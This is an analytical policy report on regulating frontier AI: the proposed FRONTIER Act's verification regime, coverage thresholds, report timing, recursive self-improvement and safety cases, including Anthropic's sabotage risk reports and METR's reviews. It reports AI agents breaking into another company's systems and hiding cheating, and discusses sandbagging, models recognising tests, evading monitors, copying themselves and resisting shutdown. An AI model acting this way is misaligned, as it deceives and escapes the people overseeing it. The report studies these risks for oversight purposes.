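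The need for capable staff was already apparent that summer. Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, shortly before the powers took effect, an AI agent had launched an unexpected cyber operation, the first such case reported.

### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would have one assessor judge whether a developer follows its framework and a different assessor judge whether the framework is good enough.

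Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance with their own frameworks. The contents of the auditor's report match the Illinois list almost word for word. Very large developers, a smaller group with higher revenues and spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. An under secretary for AI security in the department would run the system. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which in the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

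In the bioweapons example, the compliance auditor would confirm that the model stayed under 5%. The IVO could conclude that 5% was far too high, or that the test was worthless because none of the testers knew any biology.

The IVO's report must contain:

- the scope of the assessment, the period it covers, the materials reviewed and the methods used;
- anything that limited the IVO's ability to assess the framework, including material restrictions on access;
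- a detailed assessment of whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate;
- every failure, deficiency or material weakness the IVO has identified;
- the corrective actions needed to reach an acceptable level;
- a signed certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that it followed the regulations.

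Commerce could require further contents by regulation. It would have reason to borrow from Europe, since the bill does not require the IVO to state safety margins or the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

### Deadlines, updates and internal use

The IVO would decide how often to report based on how severe the risks are and how fast they are changing, but it would have to report at least every six months. New information, newly discovered abilities or material changes to a model could also trigger a supplemental report. The bill would require one if the IVO determined that these had made its finding of acceptable mitigation invalid, its recommended corrective actions inadequate, or the developer's account of its response inaccurate or misleading.

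| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to Commerce and the developer at the same time | At least every 6 months | Within 7 days of the IVO's determination |
| Developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do | Within 14 days of receiving the report | Within 7 days of receiving the report |
| IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is adequate | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
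| Developer sends Commerce its response, with the IVO's opinion | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | Within 30 days of receiving the report | No such requirement |

The supplemental report must also address whether the new problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an IVO's findings or investigate a serious incident.

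All these duties would also apply to internal use. An IVO would have to consider the risks from a model that writes the company's code or runs its experiments, even if the company never planned to sell it. Large developers would also have to send Commerce a summary of their own assessments of internal use every three months, much as they do in California.

The IVO's report would be weaker than an aircraft certificate in two ways. First, a developer could release a model without waiting for the report, because the IVO would assess the company continuously rather than approve individual releases. Second, the developer would have to describe what it will do about each recommendation, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry the recommendation out. The bill lists penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation for failures such as not hiring an IVO, withholding information from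 it, missing a reporting deadline or misrepresenting the company's response.

Commerce could close part of this gap, because its regulations must address when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until it did, a developer could receive an adverse opinion, publish a redacted copy and carry on. Commerce could compel the developer to stop only if the danger was imminent, though publicity might change its behaviour, particularly if customers, insurers or investors read these reports.

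### Licensing and immunity

To obtain a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that developers carried it out, and how its methods would keep pace with the technology. It would also have to list its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation.

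That second finding would be hard to justify for an AGI. If nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a highly capable model is deceiving its testers, no applicant can put one in a plan. Commerce must revoke a licence if new technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete, but the bill does not specify what should happen if no adequate method exists. The start date of the duty to hire an IVO depends on the first licence, so if no IVO were licensed, the duty would never begin.

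Even without such difficulties, the system would take time to set up. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have to retain an IVO within a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. If Commerce used its full 180 days, that deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment at the earliest.

An IVO could also lose its licence if it departed materially from its plan, lost its independence, or verified models that turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. In the last case, it would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make, which gives it a strong reason to document the problems it finds.

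The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill largely shields IVOs from lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The injured person or their representative would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance would not be liable. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not recover the money from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately overlooked the danger.

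One practical argument for such immunity is that few firms might enter the market without it, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any verification firm owns. But immunity would also remove an incentive that ordinarily keeps professional assessors careful, leaving the government to detect poor work.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. The secretary could also act without a referral.

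The process has two stages:

1. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there is no time. The order generally lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding from the facts at that time.

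The developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Courts could review a final order, but they could block a provisional one only in a constitutional challenge.

To prevent anyone from evading an order by altering the model, the bill would extend the order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the secretary decided otherwise. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

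These powers are the strongest in any of the US measures described here, but a model could stay in use until the government shows that catastrophe may be imminent. Aircraft certification, by contrast, requires the maker to show that an aircraft is safe before it flies. The bill would also make the emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders but leave officials with fewer options if the procedure proved too slow.

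### Support, opposition and prospects

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

OpenAI, which would have to hire an IVO, supports the bill. So does Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model and welcomes the prospect of a competitive market in verification. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. King argues mainly that it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon become outdated, and lets IVOs assess whether each framework is adequate.

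The flexibility King values could also become a weakness. Developers would choose their own IVO, and a company might prefer the most lenient licensed firm. Competition would improve verification only if Commerce's rules prevented IVOs from winning clients by being lenient. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the market and the IVOs' independence.

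The most prominent dispute has been over state law. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published in June. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, had already drawn considerable criticism for the idea. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

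The July bill would override a narrower set of laws, but the restriction would have no end date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" might protect existing obligations, but the bill does not explain it, and courts could have to decide. Even if states lost their own rules, their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over certain violations.

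Replacing state rules with the federal IVO system would improve assurance if the system worked as its sponsors intend, because no state now requires an independent judgment that a developer's safeguards are adequate. But the states' reporting duties are already law. If Congress overrode them and Commerce then licensed no capable IVOs, the country would lose working state rules and get a federal system without its most important part, the independent judgment of safeguards.

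### How the rules treat loss of control

All four US measures count a model "evading" the control of its developer or user as a possible source of catastrophic risk. But the definition covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, so an AGI's developer might have nothing to report about an ability that nobody expected. The harm must also arise from a single incident, and there might not be one if people gradually handed so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back.

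State incident reporting rules are narrower still. They count loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose agents again broke into another company's systems and tried to hide their cheating, as in OpenAI's July breach, and nobody was hurt. The only provision requiring the developer to report it would probably be a separate one on models that deceive their developers. That provision applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to produce it and there is evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company's lawyers could dispute both conditions.

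The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement for loss of control, so the government would learn of many more near misses. But the act does not define loss of control, so developers could still disagree about whether a brief escape counts. Its list of required framework contents also omits a risk included in all three state laws, that a model used internally will evade oversight. The European code is more direct, explicitly requiring every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control.

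| Regime | Status | What it requires | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own framework | Covered, but reportable as an incident only if someone is hurt or the deception provision applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own framework | Same as California |
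| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Disclosure, and compliance checked by an independent auditor | Same as California |
| EU code, Model Report | Voluntary code; the AI Act's duties enforceable since August 2026 | A demonstration of adequate safety, written by the developer | Covered as a named risk |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Proposed | Compliance checked by an independent auditor | Covered through the developer's framework |
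| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Proposed | Adequate safety, judged by a licensed outsider | Covered, including in internal use |

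## Which systems would need a report, and when?

A developer must produce a report only if both it and its model meet the law's thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. California's SB 53 uses the same figure. A hundred thousand AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

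The bill then sorts the developers of such models by size, using their accounts for the previous three years. To count as "large", a developer must both have had more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, which would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), these two thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

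### Four thresholds and three hard cases

Legislators could also go by what a model can do in tests, or by a definition of superintelligence. Three invented cases are useful for comparing the options:

- A company spends $20 billion on AI research in three years and sells nothing.
- A start-up trains an unusually efficient model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, and it performs as well as much larger ones.
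- A software firm links thousands of copies of ordinary models into a team that can do what no single copy could.

| Threshold | Company with no revenue | Efficient model | Team of ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ | Covered once it begins a large enough training run | Missed | Missed |
| Revenue and spending, as in the FRONTIER Act | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Measured capability | Covered after testing | Covered if the tests bring out its abilities | Covered only if someone tests the whole team |
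| Definition of superintelligence | Covered only if it builds such a system | Covered only if it qualifies | Depends on whether a team counts as one system |

The company with no revenue has spent double the highest spending threshold, but it fails even the $50 million revenue test, so it would not have to publish a framework, hire an auditor or retain an IVO. This matters for AGI because a developer that expects its systems to automate research may prefer to keep them in-house. A revenue test spares start-ups and universities, but a $1 billion spending test would spare them too, so legislators could drop the revenue test with little downside. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced in December 2026, that has no revenue test. The bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12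 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Training compute is a practical threshold because the developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps changing. If better methods cut it by two-thirds each year, within two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using only about 10²⁵, and the law would not cover the new model.

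The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. They must set it to capture the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. Those advances make dangerous models cheaper to train, which is usually a reason to lower the threshold. Yet the review required at least every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted. Some of this is defensible, because large training runs will become routine as chips improve, and many harmless models may cross 10²⁶. Barring reductions also stops a regulator from extending its own reach to small firms. But if the start-up's efficient model turned out to be dangerous, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law.

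The compute figure also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A developer can have a large model write training examples and then train a small model on them, and the bill does not expressly count the large model's compute towards the small one's total. The bill's drafters seem to have known about this, because they extended emergency orders to models trained largely on a restricted model's outputs. The figure does not reflect the software around the model either, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

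A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold does. A regulator might require a report on any model that can break into a well-defended company network without help. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, combines the two approaches. It presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and it lets the Commission designate a model below that figure if its capabilities are equivalent. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it meets a capability threshold, so a developer that never tests for hacking won't learn that it has to file a report. A regulator could require a short standard set of tests for every model above 10²⁵ operations, including the start-up's, and a full report only for those that do well.

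Teams of models are the hardest case. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated with one another, so tests on one agent might have missed what the group could do. The FRONTIER Act applies to one model at a time. It also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially. If a team combined models from several companies, each company could argue that its own model had contributed little. A rule for teams would have to apply to whoever runs them, and the report would have to state how many copies run at once, for how long, and how they communicate.

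### Superintelligence and its precursors

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban building any system that meets its definition of superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most definitions of AGI include a system that matches people, so this wording would ban AGI as well. Press reports gave a higher threshold. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also used "exceeds".

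Neither wording specifies which humans to use as the benchmark. On Morris and colleagues' scale, "human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of the median skilled adult, which is Level 2, or of the best person alive, which a system surpasses only at Level 5. The phrase about easy modification adds to the uncertainty, because a developer would have to show what its model could do with better tools, more memory or no safeguards, as well as what it does as sold.

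The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so the bill relies on warning signs too. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, the text as introduced defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. By the accounts of Reason and Roll Call, they include the capacity to:

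- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive people;
- modify its own functions.

Any one of these traits would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or use, even inside the company. A system that matched skilled people at most cognitive tasks could presumably do AI research, and a developer could run thousands of copies of it. An AGI would therefore fall under the first precursor whether the wording is "match" or "exceed", which makes the choice between them less important.

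Reason argues that the list already covers models now in use, and quotes the sponsors' statement when announcing the bill that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". This is a good objection, because the traits as reported have no minimum levels, so even a model that bluffs at poker would count as deceptive. The list would work better as a trigger for reports, since including a harmless system would mean some extra paperwork, whereas a violation of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison. Even for reports, a regulator would need to attach a measurable level to each trait, such as the share of a standard set of hacking tasks that a model completes.

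The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced as S. 2938, defines superintelligence more narrowly. A superintelligence must have, or be easy to modify to have, all three of these traits: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and it may be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. Developers of advanced systems would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme whether or not their systems met this definition. The programme would help Congress judge whether any of those systems could become superintelligent. The definition's imprecision does little harm, because testers would use it only to decide what to look for.

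A private member's bill in the UK Parliament, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, also aims to prevent "artificial superintelligence systems". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

A definition of superintelligence is a poor trigger for a first report, however well legislators write it, because no one can show that a system meets the definition until the system exists. Spending and training compute are crude measures, but they can bring a developer under the law before then.

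### Why a report at release comes too late

Much can go wrong before a model's release, while its developer is training it, testing it and perhaps using it to work on the company's own code. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, before any customer was involved. Thieves could copy an unreleased model, and a misaligned one could tamper with the software its developer uses to monitor it.

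S. 2938 would forbid a developer to "deploy" an advanced system without complying with the testing programme, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company that kept an AGI to itself could therefore never break this rule. The bill does require developers to take part from the time they take steps to start a training run, with fines of at least $1 million a day, so the government could learn about a system early. But complying means taking part and handing over materials on request, so a developer could comply, get a terrible test result and still release the system.

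| When the report is due | What it could cover | Nearest existing or proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute and data, expected abilities, security, results that would make the developer stop | Sanders and Casar's bill: a plan submitted before development |
| Before internal use | Test results, the model's access to company systems, monitoring | FRONTIER Act: the framework must explain how the developer makes this decision |
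| Before the model helps build its successor | Research tasks the model will do, and who checks them | SB 27: a waiting period |
| Before release | Misuse, safeguards, behaviour in customers' hands | California: a transparency report. Sanders and Casar's bill: federal approval |
| After an incident | What happened, and which earlier claims no longer hold | California, New York and Illinois: incident reports |

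A report written before training can contain only forecasts, because there is no model to test. Forecasts are still useful, since the regulator can later compare them with the results. If a developer expected its model to complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks and it completes 60%, the regulator has reason to distrust the developer's plan for its next model. Harsh penalties could discourage frank forecasts. Reason notes that criminal liability under Sanders and Casar's bill extends to reckless violations, so a forecast that a model might automate research could later serve as evidence against the people who wrote it. Long training runs also need tests before they finish, because a model may acquire a dangerous ability partway through.

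For an AGI, the report before internal use may matter most, because internal use is when the model first gets access to real systems and work. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer decide whether to begin internal use, subject to the IVO's later assessment. The developer would send the government summaries of internal risk every three months, so a model could work inside the company for most of a quarter before officials read about it. Requiring a new report for every experimental version would be impractical because developers train so many. A regulator could exempt versions confined to isolated test computers and require a report when the developer first gives a model access to the company's code, its computing clusters or the internet.

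### When AI builds its successor

Recursive self-improvement could produce new models faster than any reporting schedule could cover them. In an extreme case, a company might need six months to develop a model, with each new model halving the time needed for the next. The following four models would take three months, six weeks, three weeks and about ten days. All four would arrive within the six months that the FRONTIER Act allows between an IVO's regular reports.

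Casar wants Congress to stop recursive self-improvement and, according to Reason, said in November 2026 that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority. Asked how the bill would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term only once and doesn't define it. The September bill relies instead on the precursor about automating or greatly accelerating AI research. "Automate" might describe a simple program that runs experiments overnight. "Greatly accelerate" is unclear without a starting point and an amount. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating.

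*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI fully automates AI research and development. That is a clearer line, but a duty to produce a report that began at that point would begin too late. Suppose AI did its share of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Research could then go at most ten times faster if people still did 10% of the work, and at most a hundred times faster if they did 1%. A company that moved from 90% to 99% automation would therefore raise the limit on its speed tenfold before reaching full automation. In practice, the time that experiments take to run would also slow it down.

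Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while policymakers face a dilemma, since rules made too early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave society exposed. They want California to strengthen its evaluation system, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the new problems that self-improvement would bring. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, considers automated AI research urgent enough to warrant decisive action by Congress.

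Regulators could start collecting evidence without settling the definition. They could ask each developer to report a few quantities every month:

- the share of its research compute that AI agents use without a person approving each experiment;
- the share of code changes that take effect before any person has read them;
- the time between successive models;
- the share of a new model's training data and tests that an earlier model produced.

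A sharp rise in any of these could trigger a full report. The developer would do the counting, so someone else would have to check it, including whether people really reviewed the work they approved. A researcher who approves 500 experiments in an hour, for example, has hardly reviewed them.

SB 27 is more direct. As Lifland and colleagues describe it, the bill would start a waiting period whenever a very large developer changed a model's weights, the numerical values set in training. During this period, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill, chiefly because it might slow AI development, and they advised one of its co-sponsors. The waiting period would also give assessors time to finish a report before the model was used to develop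 its successor. Customers could use a new model before the company's own researchers did, which reverses the usual order. That makes sense if self-improvement is the main worry, but it offers no protection against misuse. The rule would also be hard to enforce where the same engineers maintain software for both customers and research.

### When findings should expire

A report describes a system at one time and in one setting. Brundage and colleagues recommended in January 2026 that audit findings include the conditions under which they are valid, and that they lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The conditions should cover the system's exact configuration and events outside the company, such as someone publishing a reliable way to bypass its safeguards.

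The conditions should also include how much the model is used. Suppose an assessor accepts a rate of one serious breach in 100,000 tasks because the company gives the model only 1,000 tasks a day, or about one breach every 100 days. If the company later gives the same model a million tasks a day, it can expect ten breaches a day.

The bills differ over which changes count. SB 27's waiting period restarts when the weights change, which is easy to check, but a new tool or a longer memory wouldn't restart it. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. That would cover the new tool but might not cover further training of a model that never leaves the company. The definition is also somewhat circular, since the developer has to know whether a change calls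 for an assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. The bill leaves officials to write more precise criteria. They could combine the two approaches and treat any change to the weights, tools, permissions or safeguards as a reason to check the findings.

Each finding needs its own conditions for remaining valid, because a change to the system may not void the whole report. Access to the internet, for example, might undermine a finding about hacking but not one about biological weapons. Each finding also needs an expiry date, perhaps six months away, because testers find new ways to draw out a model's abilities and may learn that an old test was worthless. A system that kept learning while in use would need limits on how far it could drift from the version the assessors examined, and automatic tests to detect when it exceeded them.

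The developer will usually be the first to know that a condition has failed, and may prefer not to disclose the failure. The report could therefore name a fallback in advance, such as returning to the previous version or cutting off the model's internet access until an assessor has renewed the finding. For a model that can copy itself or resist being shut down, the developer would have to show beforehand that the fallback works.

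## How would the report be structured?

The leading candidate for the report's form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. If regulators left the form to the developer, they might receive only test results, and they could not learn from those alone why the developer thinks the system is safe. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their plans for handling severe risks.

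### The parts of a safety case

For the mammogram reader, the top claim might be that hospitals using the software will miss no more cancers than hospitals where two radiologists read every scan. The claim covers the age group and scanner models the developer has chosen, with a radiologist also checking each image. The developer splits it into sub-claims, for instance that the software finds enough tumours and that radiologists stay alert when they use it. Evidence for the first sub-claim might come from 20,000 old scans with known outcomes. The developer then gives an argument for why this evidence is enough, perhaps because the scans came from the same scanners and the same mix of patients. The developer should also list the known reasons for doubt, which safety engineers call defeaters. One might be an update to a scanner's software that changes the images it produces.

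It is easy to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. If a model fails 40 hacking tasks, someone still has to explain why it could not attack in a way the tasks did not cover.

Two notations are common. Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a flow chart with rectangles for claims and parallelograms for the reasoning that connects them, ending in references to evidence. In 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Lee and colleagues use the other notation, which is called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) after its three elements. The choice matters little, because a reviewer can use either to trace which claims would no longer be supported if one test turned out to be worthless.

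*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. The developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, including the models, the other software and the people who supervise them. It replaces the promise of "no catastrophe" with a list of specific unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the model. It then divides the system into smaller units, such as one agent and its monitor, and argues that each is unlikely to cause any of these outcomes alone. Finally, it considers what the units could do together. The conclusion holds for a limited period, after which the evaluator has to reassess it.

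### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments for safety into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm even if nobody restrained it.
- **Control:** measures outside the system would prevent the harm even if the system or its users tried to cause it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
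- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts vouch for the system.

To argue that a system is unable to cause a harm, a red team lists the ways in which users or the system itself might cause it. For each, the team designs an easier task that anyone capable of the harm should be able to do. The developer then trains the model on those tasks, for example with human demonstrations, to bring out whatever ability it has. If the model still fails, it presumably cannot cause the harm either. A model that cannot keep a software project going for a day could hardly run a secret one for a month. This argument is reassuring because it does not depend on the model's aims or on whether the safeguards hold.

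The argument that a model is incapable of causing harm weakens as models improve. An AGI will pass many of the tasks, and the developer can then no longer claim inability. When it does fail, the failure is weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, because the model may be sandbagging (performing below its real ability on a test). The red team also has to be roughly as good at thinking of strategies as the users and the model, and the model may eventually be better at this than the team.

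A developer who argues that a system is trustworthy has to show that its good behaviour in tests will continue in use. Tests can easily miss rare failures that appear once customers send millions of requests. Clymer and colleagues also point out that users may collectively put more effort into getting round safeguards than testers did.

According to "Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems", developers will probably rely mainly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference to AI advisers, which requires the developer to show first that the advisers are trustworthy. The paper rates 16 example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three, so a real safety case would probably have to combine several.

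### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to use an AGI to do its AI research. From January to June, up to 10,000 copies of version 3 would work on the company's own computers, without the power to change their own permissions. The company's top claim is that, under these conditions, the chance that the copies contribute substantially to a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. Clymer and colleagues give the same figure as an example limit, and a regulator might want a lower one.

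The company then lists the outcomes it has to rule out. The system might falsify safety research, plant hidden flaws in its successor, copy itself to outside computers, or run inside the company without supervision. Five sub-claims cover these outcomes.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: the system cannot carry out a long, harmful project in secret | Tests in which staff train and instruct it to do exactly that | Outside testers with better methods get it to succeed |
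| Behaviour: it does not try to undermine the company's oversight | Tests in many realistic settings, training records, logs of early use | A clear attempt during real work, or signs that it behaves better when it recognises a test |
| Security: neither the system nor a thief can copy it out of the company | Attempted break-ins by hired specialists, records of outgoing data | A successful break-in, or a large transfer that nobody can explain |
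| Oversight: people would notice a harmful action and stop it in time | Drills with planted harmful actions, showing how many staff catch and how fast | Missed drills, or a large share of the system's work that nobody monitors |
| Organisation: the company runs its safeguards as described, and staff can halt the work | An outside audit, incident records, private interviews with staff | A safeguard that was off for months, or a warning that managers ignored |

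The capability sub-claim is narrow because the company cannot claim that an AGI it uses for AI research is unable to do that research. It can claim only that the system could not do serious harm unnoticed, and it might not be able to claim even that about a more capable successor.

The company also needs an argument that joins the sub-claims. A simple one is that a catastrophe requires the system to attempt something harmful and the attempt to succeed. Suppose the evidence on capabilities and behaviour puts the chance of an attempt at 1%, and the evidence on security and oversight puts the chance that an attempt would succeed at 5%. The overall risk would then be 0.05%, half the limit.

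But the two figures may not be independent. A system that attempts sabotage after doing well in the behaviour tests has probably evaded detection in those tests, and may be able to evade the monitors too. If such a system would succeed half the time, the risk is 0.5%, five times the limit. A reviewer should therefore ask how well the safeguards would work against a system that had already evaded detection in the tests.

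The organisation sub-claim supports all the others, because the company's evidence describes how it believes its safeguards run, and that belief can be wrong, as Anthropic's was. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

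OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's earlier tests had not captured. These failures were a defeater for a behaviour claim. OpenAI paused access, and built new tests and better monitoring before restoring limited access. If a safety case had named such failures in advance as a reason to stop, OpenAI would have been obliged to pause, and outsiders could have checked whether it did.

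### What companies have published

The closest existing documents to such a report are Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models will act against its intentions, which the evaluator METR has reviewed. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was written as practice for possible later obligations. It concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Two of its three main claims about Claude Opus 4 are inability arguments: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks. The third is that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

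METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal. METR also asked Anthropic to identify defeaters by making clear which evidence would change the conclusion if it proved wrong. The review process improved the argument before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them.

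By February 2026 the disagreements were more serious. Anthropic claimed that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marked this claim "uncertain", although METR agreed that the overall risk was very low. METR worried that the model had recognised some tests as tests, and objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's independent abilities was a small survey of employees. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

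A separate report from the same month comes closest to the worked example. In it, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on another small staff survey, counted a missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic then prepared changes, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers them, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

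A regulator who heard only that METR agreed would have missed all this. In its sabotage reviews, METR grades each major claim separately on the information provided, the quality of the reasoning and whether METR agrees. An official assessor should do the same, because a company that reaches a correct conclusion through bad reasoning may reach a wrong one next time.

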